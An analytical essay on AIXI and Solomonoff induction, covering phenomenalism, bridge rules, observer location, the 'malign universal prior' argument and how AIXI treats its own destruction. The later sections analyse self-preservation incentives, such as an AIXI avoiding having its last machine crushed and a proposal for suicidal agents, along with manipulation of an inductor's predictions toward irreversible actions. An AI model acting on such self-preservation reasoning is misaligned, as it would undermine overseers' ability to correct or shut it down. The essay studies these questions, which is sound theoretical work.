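A camera reading need not be so elusive. A commenter on Schwarz's summary suggested that a statement about experience might be true in virtue of physical facts, as "There is a chair here" is. Schwarz replied that one could then in principle deduce the statement from the physical facts, which he doesn't think is possible for pain. It does seem possible for a camera, since someone who knew the voltages and the wiring could work out that the reading was red. AIXI's percepts can therefore be ordinary physical facts about an input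 register, even though $\xi$ contains only symbols.

Sellars's objection about borrowed words also has little force here, because AIXI doesn't describe its percepts. It receives a 1 or a 0, and "red" is only a convenient name for one of them.

### Taking the programs out of the prior

Programs 2, 3 and 4 always make the same predictions, so one can combine them into a single hypothesis, "red whatever the agent does", with a total weight of 5. The only other hypothesis, with weight 1, is that the reading is red after an even number of flips and white after an odd number. The probability that the first flip leaves the reading red is 5/6, as it was with four programs. But the question about the card no longer makes sense, because neither hypothesis includes a card.

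Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove a result that makes this possible for the whole of $M$. Their proof uses the way a universal machine reads its programs. Every program that produces output has the form $I(i)p$, where the code $I(i)$ picks out a particular machine $T_i$ and $p$ is the input to that machine. The lengths of the two parts add up, so the weights multiply. Collecting all the programs that begin with the same code gives

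$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\, \nu_i(x), \qquad \nu_i(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, T_i(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

with the same rule against double counting as before. Here $\nu_i(x)$ is the chance that $T_i$ prints something beginning with $x$ when a fair coin supplies its input.

Each $\nu_i$ is a semimeasure. It assigns probabilities to strings of percepts, but, as with $M$, the probabilities of a string's one-percept extensions may sum to less than the probability of the string itself, because a machine can stop producing output. The $\nu_i$ include every semimeasure that a computer can approximate from below.

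Wood and colleagues also prove the converse. Someone could list these semimeasures without considering programs and give each a positive weight. If a computer can approximate the weights from below and they add up to no more than 1, the weighted sum of the semimeasures is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. (Both results exclude the empty string.) So a person who could look up the value of $M$ for any string still couldn't tell whether someone had built it from programs or from probabilities for percepts.

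The same semimeasure can appear many times in the sum, once for each machine that produces it. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang adds up these entries. The weight of a semimeasure is then the chance that a random program begins with a code for one of the machines that produce it. A semimeasure can have a large weight because it has one short code or a great many long ones.

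More than the card disappears in this form. Lang gives an example with two semimeasures, $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$, and a third that is an even mixture of them, $\nu = \frac{1}{2}\nu_0 + \frac{1}{2}\nu_1$. Giving each of the three a weight of 1/3 produces

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\nu + \tfrac{1}{3}\nu_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nu_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu_1$$

On the left, there is a one-in-three chance that something like a coin toss decided which of two courses the world would take. On the right, there was no toss, and the agent doesn't know which course the world is on. Lang regards these as different priors over hypotheses. Each string of percepts has the same probability under both priors, so no percept is evidence for or against a toss.

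Even the connection with program length depends on how we write $M$. Sterkenburg reports a theorem showing that the coin that supplies the programs needn't be fair. If it lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program's weight depends on how many 1s it contains as well as on its length, yet with suitable universal machines the class of priors is exactly the same. So the 2/5 for the white card is a fact about one description of $M$ or $\xi$, not about how they predict percepts.

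### When must two models share a variable?

Predictions can still sometimes be informative about what lies behind the percepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses.

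They assume that the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the value of each agent's hidden variable, a condition they call mediation. Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which requires each observation on its own to determine the variable's value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so either one determines it, and given the temperature, their detailed states are independent.

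The conditions suffice because any information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share must pass through Bob's variable, whichever one he uses. If Alice can work out her variable from either observation alone, it is part of what they share, so Bob's variable determines it. The proof that redundancy is necessary has Bob use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, which makes him close to being a phenomenalist. This choice is allowed because once $X_1$ is fixed, there is no connection left to explain. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if $X_1$ alone determines it, and the same argument applies to $X_2$.

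The colour of the card fails the redundancy test badly. Let $X_1$ be the first reading and $X_2$ the reading after one flip. $X_1$ is red on all four programs, so it leaves the card's colour at even odds, which is one bit of uncertainty. $X_2$ is white with probability 1/6, and a white reading determines the colour. With probability 5/6 it is red, which leaves odds of 2 to 3, or 0.97 bits. The average uncertainty after $X_2$ is $\frac{5}{6} \times 0.97$, or about 0.81 bits, and redundancy requires it to be zero or close to zero. So Bob could match Alice's predictions perfectly without having any variable that corresponds to the colour of the card.

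A better camera may not fix this. Suppose the camera reports on two separate patches of the card, and the hypotheses also include programs on which everything is white. Each patch shows whether the card or the lamp is red, and given that fact, the patches are independent. Alice's variable "the card or the lamp is red" therefore passes both tests, and Bob must have an equivalent variable. "The card is red" still fails, because a white card in red light looks red in both patches. The theorem therefore applies only to how the card looks, unless Alice and Bob both know that the lamp is white, in which case the two variables coincide and it also applies to the card's colour.

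Wentworth and Lorell point out that minds seem to converge on similar concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This makes it plausible that many variables in the world leave traces in many places. Cards and lamps in ordinary life leave plenty of traces, and people can walk up to them and turn them over. Problems arise with variables that leave too few traces in the percepts a particular agent can get.

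### A forecasting device or a description of a room?

A program in the sum can be read in two ways. On the instrumentalist reading, it is a device for forecasting percepts, and its internal states are just the workings of the device. On the realist reading, it is a candidate description of whatever produces the percepts, so program 4 is true or false depending on whether there is a white card in the room.

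The instrumentalist reading has a natural mathematical form. As Sterkenburg explains, every measure that gives positive probability to every string corresponds to a predictor, and a mixture of measures corresponds to a pool of predictors. The probability of the next bit is

$$P(b \mid x) = \sum_i w_x(i)\, P_i(b \mid x)$$

where $P_i$ is the forecast of predictor $i$, and $w_x(i)$ is its initial weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the past data $x$, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The agent resembles someone who takes advice from many forecasters and trusts each according to its record. She needn't think that any of them understands the weather.

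Other presentations sound more realist. Lang starts from the assumption that "our world is computed" and describes the semimeasures as probabilistic physical laws from which history is a sample. But when asked whether he really expects the world to be a sample from this distribution, he says his intuition is that "it's just a useful model". He finds its dependence on the universal machine unnatural, and he isn't sure that the universe is discrete or computed.

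The realist and instrumentalist readings give different reasons for considering only computable hypotheses. For the realist, the restriction is an assumption about the world, which Sterkenburg finds hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's joke that nature, as far as Schervish knows, isn't limited to what statisticians can compute. For the instrumentalist, the restriction is about forecasters. Nobody can use an uncomputable method, so it is enough to do nearly as well as any computable one. But the combined predictor isn't computable either. If only computable methods count as methods, the instrumentalist is recommending something that isn't a method. Sterkenburg considers widening the class to what a computer can approximate from below. $M$ belongs to this wider class, but the predictions derived from it by conditioning don't.

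So each reading has to justify its restriction. The two differ more sharply over the card. A realist can take the claim that the probability of a white card is 2/5 literally, while an instrumentalist has to treat the figure as a by-product of how someone happened to write down the prior.

To justify the 2/5, the realist needs a reason to think that shorter programs are more likely to be true, not just good at predicting. The loss bound is not such a reason, because it concerns percepts, and programs 2, 3 and 4 predict equally well. The fact that probabilities can't add up to more than 1 is not one either. Because there are infinitely many programs, it implies that only finitely many of them can have a weight above any given level, so sufficiently long programs must have very small weights. But it does not determine the weights of any particular 19-bit and 20-bit program, and it allows program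 2 to have ten times the weight of program 4. The realist may still be right to prefer simple descriptions of the room, and most scientists would probably agree with her, but the preference is an extra premise.

### Does a program explain why the percepts come as they do?

Smart, Armstrong and Mackie objected that phenomenalism leaves nothing to make its conditionals about experience true. This objection seems weaker against an agent whose hypotheses are mechanisms. For example, we can use program 1 to explain why the camera would read white if the agent flipped the switch. In that program, the card is white and the switch turns the lamp white.

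The preference for short programs reproduces part of the argument from coincidence. On the twenty visits, the look and the feel of paper always went together. If they came and went in no particular pattern, a program that lists looks and feels separately needs 40 bits for the data. A program that lists one bit per visit and uses it for both needs 20, plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction to use it twice. Ignoring the bits for that instruction, the second program gets $2^{20}$ times as much weight, which is the same factor that made the coincidence so improbable if there was no paper.

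A program that predicts both the look and the feel of a sheet of paper might compute the sheet and derive both from it, or it might print every bit twice. The second program is likely to be shorter, and its instruction is what a phenomenalist means by a basic law that connects the look with the feel. Anything the percepts have in common can shorten the program, whether or not a common cause is responsible. The realist can reply that printing every bit twice won't be enough once there is also a sound of tearing, a shadow and a smell of smoke when the paper burns, and that at some point computing the sheet takes a shorter program. That seems plausible for the percepts people actually have, but it is still a guess about the lengths of programs.

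Predicting a percept with a program also doesn't explain the percept. It is a mathematical fact that program 1 outputs "white" after a flip, and this would be true even if there were no cameras. The fact explains why this camera would read white only if something in the room works the way the program does, which the realist asserts and the instrumentalist doesn't. An instrumentalist who relies on the forecast without saying why it is reliable still has to explain its reliability, as the phenomenalist does.

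The agent is in neither position. After the flip that leaves the reading red, it is certain, given the four programs, that another flip would leave it red, but not why. It assigns probability 1/5 to the lamp changing but the card being red, 2/5 to the card being red and the switch being dead, and 2/5 to an unchangeable lamp shining red light on a white card. A phenomenalist holds that the conditional is true and that nothing makes it true. The agent treats it as true for one of these three reasons, but can't tell which.

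These programs are also a problem for factual phenomenalism. Programs 2 and 4 agree on every percept the agent would get from any sequence of flips, so if each describes a possible situation, the facts about this agent's actual and possible percepts don't determine whether the switch works. Bolender could answer that his sensory Book covers much more than one agent's percepts. It would include what a visitor would see if she unscrewed the lamp, so it would differ between the two situations. This is a good answer if the room has visitors, but AIXI's conditionals cover only its own actions and input. If the agent can only flip a switch, those conditionals are a weak basis for a physical world.

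In the final version of his theory, Bolender adds that the sensory facts don't depend on any nonsensory facts. Without this condition, the physical facts and the sensory facts might both depend on facts of some third kind, in which case the physical wouldn't really depend on the sensory. All four programs in the table derive the reading from a card, a lamp and a switch. Anyone who is a realist about one of these programs, taking it as a true description of the room, has an answer to Smart, Armstrong and Mackie, but she is no longer a phenomenalist because she makes the sensory facts depend on nonsensory ones.

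## Does perceptual relativity return as the problem of locating the observer?

The four programs for the card and the lamp didn't have to specify which camera the percepts came from, because their world contained only one. A real room might contain three cameras, a mirror and a window. To output a percept, a program that computes such a room needs a bridge rule that picks out one of the cameras and turns the light falling on it into bits in the right order. Without a bridge rule, a program could compute a universe, including every atom of the camera, and still produce nothing that the inductor could compare with its data.

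This resembles Chisholm's red book under a blue light, since the reading depends on the object, the light and the camera together. If the recurrence argument is right, this is the first place where a problem should arise.

### Cai's grid

Rob Bensinger, in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, explains why bridge rules are necessary with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai receives colours in groups of four, and its working assumption is that it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is white, black or grey, and fixed laws determine how each tile changes, depending only on the tiles directly beside, above and below it. Cai guesses that the four colours in each group come from its four neighbours. So far it has received these:

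| Time | Below | Left | Above | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta |
| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |

Hypothesis A has a simple bridge rule, in which black tiles produce cyan, white tiles produce yellow and grey tiles produce magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

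According to A, the top row is now white, white, grey; the middle row has Cai between two white tiles; and the bottom row is all black. The tile above Cai is between a white tile and a grey one, so it will turn black. The grey corner tile will swap with the white tile to Cai's right. Cai should therefore receive cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta next.

Hypothesis B keeps only the law that grey and white neighbours swap, and compensates with a more complicated bridge rule, on which a grey tile produces cyan if it is above Cai and magenta if it is in any other direction. According to A, the cyan from above at time 3 occurred because the tile had turned black, whereas according to B the tile was grey and Cai's senses misrepresented it. Someone who looks at the book and doesn't see red has a similar choice, since she can attribute this to the book or to her glasses.

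The inductor doesn't weight bridge rules separately, because only a program's total length affects its weight. Suppose, for illustration, that A needs 60 bits for its physics and 10 for its bridge rule, while B needs 40 and 20. B is 10 bits shorter and gets about a thousand times A's weight. If the exception for tiles above Cai took 15 more bits, A would be 5 bits shorter than B and get 32 times B's weight.

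Unlike programs 2, 3 and 4 in the card example, A and B eventually predict different percepts, so Cai may find out which is better. Bensinger argues that Cai can't judge the physics without also judging the bridge rule. With a complicated enough bridge rule, the universe could consist of a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some elaborate experience. If the bridge rule has to be as simple as possible, the world consists of objects shaped exactly like the agent's experiences, so existing is the same as being experienced.

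That second world is close to a phenomenalist's, although Mill would add the possible experiences that nobody is having. The inductor doesn't exclude it in advance. A program with no world behind its percepts needs no code for a bridge rule, but it has to produce all the regularities in the percepts some other way.

Cai would still need a bridge if it called its tiles cyan, yellow and magenta instead of black, white and grey. Bensinger points out that a hypothesised cyan tile is a different kind of thing from a cyan percept, and something has to connect them.

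### Physics without a point of view

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks the need for bridge rules shows that something has gone wrong. She told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the laws of physics alone are not a valid hypothesis for an agent like AIXI. Those laws describe fields and particles, not what someone will see if she turns her head two degrees to the right. Physicists admire their theories for being simple, but Kosoy calls the translation from fields to camera pixels "monstrous".

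She objects partly to how people motivate a preference for short programs. They usually appeal to Occam's razor and the success of simple physical theories. But modern physics gives no observer a special place, while every one of AIXI's hypotheses has to single out AIXI. If the bridge rule is longer than the laws of physics, the success of simple laws is a poor reason to expect the whole program to be short.

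Kosoy also describes someone throwing a towel over the camera, which turns every pixel black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics continues. Another is that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes once all the pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss the second hypothesis at once, since one camera shouldn't affect the laws of nature, but for AIXI it is only slightly longer than the first.

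The exception adds little to the program's length because the program already includes a bridge rule. A physicist stating the exception would have to specify which of the universe's cameras matters and what it means for that camera's pixels to be black. The program only has to test whether its own output is all zeros. If the test and the new constant take 30 bits, the strange hypothesis starts with about a billionth of the weight of the ordinary one, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. But the 30-bit figure is a guess, and a 10-bit exception would start at about one in a thousand. Experience with lens caps and dark nights would also eliminate many of these hypotheses. Still, the example shows that the prior treats events that are simple for the observer as simple for the universe.

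Kosoy's other example is evolution. People treat the fact that evolution explains their existence as evidence for the theory, but she says that agents like AIXI can't reason this way because they define everything in terms of their own experiences. This seems too strong if the hypotheses are programs, because a program that computes a universe from its beginning also computes whatever led to the camera. But she is right that the formulas assume a stream of percepts and don't explain why there is one.

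### What a location costs

A natural retort, which Kosoy considers herself, is that a few hundred extra bits don't matter much, because the agent soon learns them. Some invented numbers help to show how strong this retort is. Suppose that a 300-bit program computes the world, and that the observer could be in any of $10^{60}$ places. Picking out one place takes

$$\log_2 10^{60} = 60 \times \log_2 10 \approx 199 \text{ bits}$$

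if every place has an address of the same length. Allow another 100 bits for a decoder, which turns the physical states at that place into percepts.

| Part of the program | Bits |
|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the world | 300 |
| Address of the observer | 199 |
| Decoder | 100 |
| Total | 599 |

The address and decoder reduce the program's weight by a factor of $2^{299}$, or about $10^{90}$. But the loss bound depends on the program's length, not its weight, so if the program describes the camera correctly, the inductor loses at most about 599 bits over the camera's whole life. The address accounts for a third of that limit. By comparison, an agent that gave every bit a probability of one half would lose 10,000 bits on a single black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels.

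The world may also contain a million places where the same decoder produces exactly the same stream of percepts. Each has its own program, and $M$ adds up their weights:

$$10^6 \times 2^{-599} \approx 2^{-579}$$

The million copies therefore remove about 20 bits, which lowers the bound to about 579. This holds even if the agent doesn't know which copy it is.

In Kosoy's account, the agent has to learn what it is. It initially treats being a computer and being a random clump of dust as about equally plausible, because the two are about equally hard to specify. But most clumps of dust would produce something like noise, and programs that output noise soon fail to match the agent's observations, such as pictures of a room.

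The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the shortest programs divide neatly into a world and an address. A program might use the same bits twice, first to compute the world and then as the coordinates of a place in it. An observer at those coordinates would need almost no further address. The bound still holds, because it only requires that some 599-bit program of the kind in the table exists, and a shorter program would lower it. But if programs can reuse bits this way, it is hard to tell which places have short addresses.

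Kosoy's better answer to the retort is that low loss doesn't guarantee that an agent does well. She and Alexander Appel describe a game in which the agent gets a reward only if it enters the right password. If the password has 20 bits and the agent considers all possibilities equally likely, it will need about half a million attempts on average. Yet its total loss in predicting the outcomes is only 20 bits, because it correctly expects almost every attempt to fail.

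This is a good reason not to confuse bits of loss with time or reward. It's less clear that finding the observer is like guessing a password. A camera gives the agent thousands of bits whatever it does, and most of them are evidence about where the camera is. The comparison works better for practical learning methods, which can't consider every program at once and may take much longer to find a hypothesis when its bridge rule is long.

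### Observers who are easy to find

The calculation gave every place an address of the same length, but some places are easier to describe than others. "The centre of the grid" is a short description of a tile, while most tiles in a large grid need a row and a column. When several observers have had the same percepts, the inductor gives the most weight to being the one with the shortest address.

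Carlsmith imagines a million people called Joe, each alone in one of a million identical white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. Each Joe knows the setup but can't see his own number. Suppose the shortest way to pick out a Joe is by his room number in binary, and each extra binary digit halves the probability he should give to being in that room. Since 1 has one binary digit and 10 has four (1010), each Joe should think he is eight times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. Room 1 gets a probability of about 5 percent and room 1,000,000 gets about one in ten million, whereas each room would get one in a million if every Joe were equally likely.

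Carlsmith finds this very hard to believe, since the Joes are all equally real and their room numbers don't seem to have any such power. He makes the point with a bet, which is easy to adapt to these weights. Someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, without being able to tell the two occasions apart. The binary number 2 has one more digit than 1, so on each occasion she gives room 1 a probability of 2/3. She is offered a bet that pays \$40 in room 1 and costs \$60 in room 2. Its expected value is

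$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 40 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 60 \approx 6.67$$

so she accepts on both occasions and ends up \$20 poorer.

The bias does little harm to prediction, though. When the Joe in room 1,000,000 opens his door and reads the number, he loses about 23.3 bits, compared with about 19.9 if he had considered all the rooms equally likely. The Joe in room 1 loses only 4.3. So beliefs that Carlsmith considers absurd add only about 3 bits to the loss of even the worst-off Joe.

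The bias also has one advantage when there are infinitely many Joes. They can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. Any ordinary probability distribution over all of them has to favour some, and address length is at least a general rule for choosing which. That doesn't make it a good rule, or explain why a million Joes should get unequal probabilities when equal ones are possible.

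Carlsmith's more practical objection is that nobody knows which addresses are short. The rooms could have numbers that increase from left to right and hats on their doors that get larger from right to left. The shortest program might use the numbers, the hats or something nobody has thought of, and the answer may change with the universal machine. It might also pick a Joe at random, which would give all of them the same weight. So the odd conclusion about room 1 comes from a guess about which programs are short, not from the inductor itself, and people who hope for more sensible conclusions are guessing too.

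### When somebody else controls the short address

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that intelligent beings in other universes could try to influence the prior's predictions, which would be worse than an odd verdict. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's summary of the argument, starts from the fact that the sum includes programs for a great many universes. Some very simple rules, such as those of Conway's Game of Life (a grid in which cells switch on and off depending on their neighbours), can produce very complicated behaviour, so some of these universes may contain intelligent beings with goals. If those beings realise that somebody might use the prior to make decisions, they have a reason to influence what it predicts.

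They could do this by arranging what happens at places with short addresses. Suppose they copy an inductor's percepts accurately at such a place until an important moment, and then change them. The program that computes their universe and reads off that place fits all the data up to that moment. If it takes 500 bits and the program with the real camera takes 599, the inductor gives the false program $2^{99}$ times as much weight. At the important moment, the inductor therefore assigns almost all its probability to the wrong percept.

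The loss bound still holds. The mistake adds about 99 bits of loss, well within the limit of 599, and the false program then drops out. But the bound limits only the total loss, so a large part of it can still fall on the prediction that matters most. If AIXI has just done something irreversible because of that prediction, excellent predictions later won't help much.

In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retells the story from the beings' side. He imagines that our civilisation lasts for an extremely long time, spreads widely and discovers that the universe's physics is extremely simple in a particular computational model. People might then wonder whether they exist in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior (another name for $M$). He admits the story isn't particularly realistic.

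*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a serious difficulty for that argument. The prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it. It's then unclear what it would mean for them to search for universes where someone uses it. They might still make rough estimates, as people do when they discuss which laws of physics are simple. But the argument then depends on those estimates being good enough to copy a particular agent's percepts, which is much harder to believe than that simple universes can contain life.

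The beings also have no obvious way to know which places in their universe a program will read, but they may not need to know exactly. If they control one in every thousand places with short addresses, a program needs only about 10 extra bits to specify one of theirs. Whether the false program is shorter depends on many such bit counts, which nobody has calculated. The 99-bit difference above was invented, and the real difference could just as well have the opposite sign.

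### Is a hypothesis without a room a mistake?

All these complaints assume that the inductor should end up with a program that computes the real room and finds the real camera in it. Carlsmith says he is more confident that he is an observer in an external world than that such a world is the simplest explanation of his experience. A commenter replied that this gets the standard of success wrong. If there is an external world, the inductor will probably notice fairly soon. If some non-physical hypothesis is simpler and accounts for the percepts better, using it isn't a failure.

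This is the instrumentalist reading again, and it answers some of the complaints well. An instrumentalist doesn't mind if the best program contains no camera. She doesn't need to decide which Joe she is, as long as all of them will go on having the same percepts. She can also accept a long bridge rule, since she never claimed that her hypotheses were as elegant as physics.

The reply is less helpful when the Joes are about to open their doors, because their different addresses then lead to different predictions. It doesn't help at all with Christiano's beings. Their program has predicted every percept correctly so far, so an instrumentalist has no grounds for rejecting it until it fails. A realist could at least say that she has independent reasons to believe in the room and the camera. But those reasons would have to come from outside the inductor's prior, and she would need to explain why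 her assumptions are more reliable.

### Chisholm's blue light again

A program for the red book alone doesn't determine a camera reading, just as the book's colour alone doesn't determine how it will look. But the program in the table computes the entire world, including the lamp and any tinted filter on the lens. The 300 bits for the world therefore already settle the conditions that Chisholm used in his examples. They don't specify which camera belongs to the agent or how the camera's states become bits.

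The more detailed the physics is, the less the bridge rule has to cover. Cai's hypothesis B contains no eyes or optics, so the bridge rule has to include the exception that grey looks cyan from above. If Cai's world had smaller tiles, some of them might form a tinted filter above it, and the exception would become part of the physics. More detailed physics can account in this way for most of what philosophers call perceptual relativity, but not for the agent's own location, because a complete description of every camera still doesn't specify which one is supplying the percepts.

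Kosoy's objection also differs from Chisholm's because it concerns the length of a bridge rule, not an endless regress. A bridge rule can mention physical things freely, and the one in the example is finite, at 299 bits. Kosoy considers that long, but Lewis would have welcomed a rule of that length.

Locating the observer lowers a hypothesis's weight by a finite factor only if a finite rule can do it. The calculation assumed a single decoder that never changes, so a camera that wears out or gets a new lens would need a longer rule. It also assumed that the right world is computable. Under these assumptions, the objection that defeated a claim about meaning only lowers the weight of a hypothesis, and percepts can offset that reduction.

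The unequal addresses create a new problem, one with no counterpart in Chisholm's argument. If one woman looks at the red book through tinted glasses and another looks at it without them, an observer is no more likely to be one of them just because her location is easier to describe. But before any percepts arrive, the inductor assigns a higher probability to being whichever woman has the shorter address and decoder, because the agent represents its uncertainty about where it is by the lengths of programs.

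## What if the agent's own body or sensors change?

In Chisholm's doorknob example, the woman feels nothing because her arm is paralysed, although nothing is wrong with the doorknob or the light. Something similar can happen to an agent that predicts percepts. Dust may settle on its camera, a motor may jam, or an accident may damage the computer that makes its predictions.

Dust on the lens is the easiest case. A program can model the lens as well as the room, so the agent can weigh "the room is getting darker" against "the lens is getting dirty", much as it weighed the card against the lamp. A program can model a jammed motor in the same way. Damage to the agent's computer is harder to model. AIXI is uncomputable and its hypotheses are programs, so none of them can contain a working copy of AIXI that an accident then damages.

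### The anvil

Bensinger imagines that engineers have somehow built AIXI and reward it for scientific discoveries. AIXI does so well that they let it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

AIXI compares the percepts it might receive after the anvil lands, and he argues that its hypotheses don't include receiving none. He thinks adding a "halt" instruction to the programs wouldn't help, because the instruction takes extra bits. AIXI has never seen its percepts end, so a program that fits the same history and continues without halting will always be shorter. He says the same about programs that switch to a special "death" symbol and repeat it forever.

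The other part is about computation. AIXI could learn all the physics of its hardware, including that an anvil would flatten it, and still not conclude that its thinking would stop or its memories might change. This is because its formula fixes how it will choose at every later step, whatever a program predicts about the hardware.

Even if all this is right, AIXI will drop the anvil only if it expects more reward from doing so. As one commenter pointed out, showing that AIXI might fail to protect itself doesn't prove that it will destroy itself.

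### Programs that stop printing

Under the usual definition of $M$, AIXI has hypotheses on which percepts end, so Bensinger's claim that it has none is false. These hypotheses are programs that stall after a few bits, which they can do without a halt instruction. Suppose that after some history the next bit is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.3. The missing 0.1 belongs to programs that print the history and nothing more. Bensinger mentions such programs in a footnote, where he notes that one can rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. With that change, AIXI becomes certain that another percept will come, and his claim is true.

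His point about extra bits holds only for some programs. A program's decoder might wait for each pulse on the camera's cable and print a bit when the pulse arrives. If the modelled anvil cuts the modelled cable, no more pulses arrive and the program waits forever, even though it has no instruction to stop. A program that instead reads the cable's voltage at every tick of a clock would print 0s forever.

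Suppose the waiting program takes 600 bits, the clock program takes 605, and no others matter. Both fit the history, but the waiting program has 32 times the weight, so AIXI gives a probability of 32/33, or about 97 percent, to receiving nothing after the anvil lands. If the lengths were swapped, that probability would be about 3 percent. Nobody knows which kind of decoder is shorter in a realistic case, so the mathematics doesn't show whether AIXI expects to survive the anvil.

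### Missing probability as the chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If $h$ is the history, $a$ the next action and $\nu$ the agent's model of the environment, the chance of death at the next step is

$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

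AIXI needs a percept before it can choose another action, so if no percept arrives, it stops acting as well.

They prove that this kind of death is equivalent, for an agent that maximises expected reward, to entering a state where it gets a reward of zero at every step and can never leave. Every policy (a rule for choosing actions from histories) has the same value either way. So AIXI doesn't need a concept of death to avoid it. (They count rewards that arrive before death. The formula for AIXI given earlier is harsher, because it includes only programs that supply percepts all the way to step $m$. A program that stops sooner adds nothing to the sum, not even the rewards it paid out on the way.)

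Death has a fixed value of zero, so an agent that knows its true environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and some action is worth more than zero. If its rewards are always negative, it seeks certain death whenever it can. Subtracting the same amount from every reward ordinarily doesn't change what an agent does, but here it can. If an agent would get 0.3 per step by staying alive, subtracting 1 from every reward changes this to −0.7, and the agent then prefers death, which is still worth 0. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest designing agents to be suicidal, so that they destroy themselves before they become capable enough to be dangerous, though they admit that a suicidal agent would also be a risk.

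AIXI doesn't know its true environment, and surviving misleads it. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two environments that differ only in that one of them kills it with probability 1/10 at each step. After it has survived 20 steps, its belief in the risky one is

$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{0.9^{20} + 1} \approx 0.11$$

After surviving 20 steps, the agent in this example puts its chance of dying at the next step at about 1 percent, even if the true chance is 10 percent. At that true chance, only about 12 percent of agents would last 20 steps. Only the agent's own death could be evidence for the risky environment, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the actions it takes, even in a risky environment.

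The result doesn't extend to actions that AIXI never takes. If walking along a cliff is safe and jumping off is fatal, an AIXI that only walks gets no evidence about whether jumping would kill it. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.5 per step on the cliff and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it would survive the jump and get 1 per step at the bottom. The expected reward from jumping is 0.4 per step, so it stays on the cliff. If it put the chance of survival at 60 percent, it would jump. Interpreting the missing probability as death therefore lets AIXI avoid the anvil, but whether it does depends on probabilities that may come almost entirely from program lengths.

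### Death or ignorance?

A program can stop printing for reasons unrelated to the agent's death, for example because it is searching for a number that doesn't exist. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. They think treating the missing probability as ignorance is just as natural. On that view, some of the agent's predictors make no prediction about what comes next, so the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures and judges each policy by the worst of these distributions.

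If zero is the lowest possible reward, this gives the same values as death does, because the worst future pays nothing. Their example of a "perilous" environment shows what happens otherwise. A safe action always pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is an even chance that no percept arrives, then or later. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. If missing percepts mean death, always taking the risky action is worth

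$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2 \times 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

and always playing safe is worth 1. If missing percepts mean ignorance, the worst future still pays 1 at every step, since no reward is lower than that, so the risky policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\,(1 + 2^{-t}) = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

and the agent prefers it. The last two rows of the table subtract 1 from every reward.

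| Safe and risky rewards | Missing percepts mean | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | death | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 1 | ignorance | 0 | 1/3 |

The subtraction reverses the agent's preference on the death reading but makes no difference on the ignorance reading, so the ignorance reading removes the strange switch to suicide. But on that reading the agent takes a gamble that really might end its percepts, because it assumes it will receive a reward of at least 1 per step afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance by itself doesn't justify assuming the worst.

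The formulas allow percepts to end but don't specify what that means for the agent. Someone has to assign a value to a history that ends, because the percepts can't determine it.

### What can damage teach?

A commenter who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter reported that Hutter doesn't expect it to matter in practice. When an agent writes on paper, its camera shows its hand holding the pen. From many such observations it will build a model of its own hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its action symbols.

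Another commenter imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places. Suppose falling objects have crushed nine of its ten machines, and each machine's feed went blank when it was crushed. A program that blanks the feed of every crushed machine is simpler than one that makes an exception for the tenth. If the exception takes 20 bits, the program containing it gets about a millionth of the simpler program's weight. AIXI would then expect everything to go blank if the last machine were crushed, and it would avoid letting that happen if it also expected the rewards to drop to the lowest possible value.

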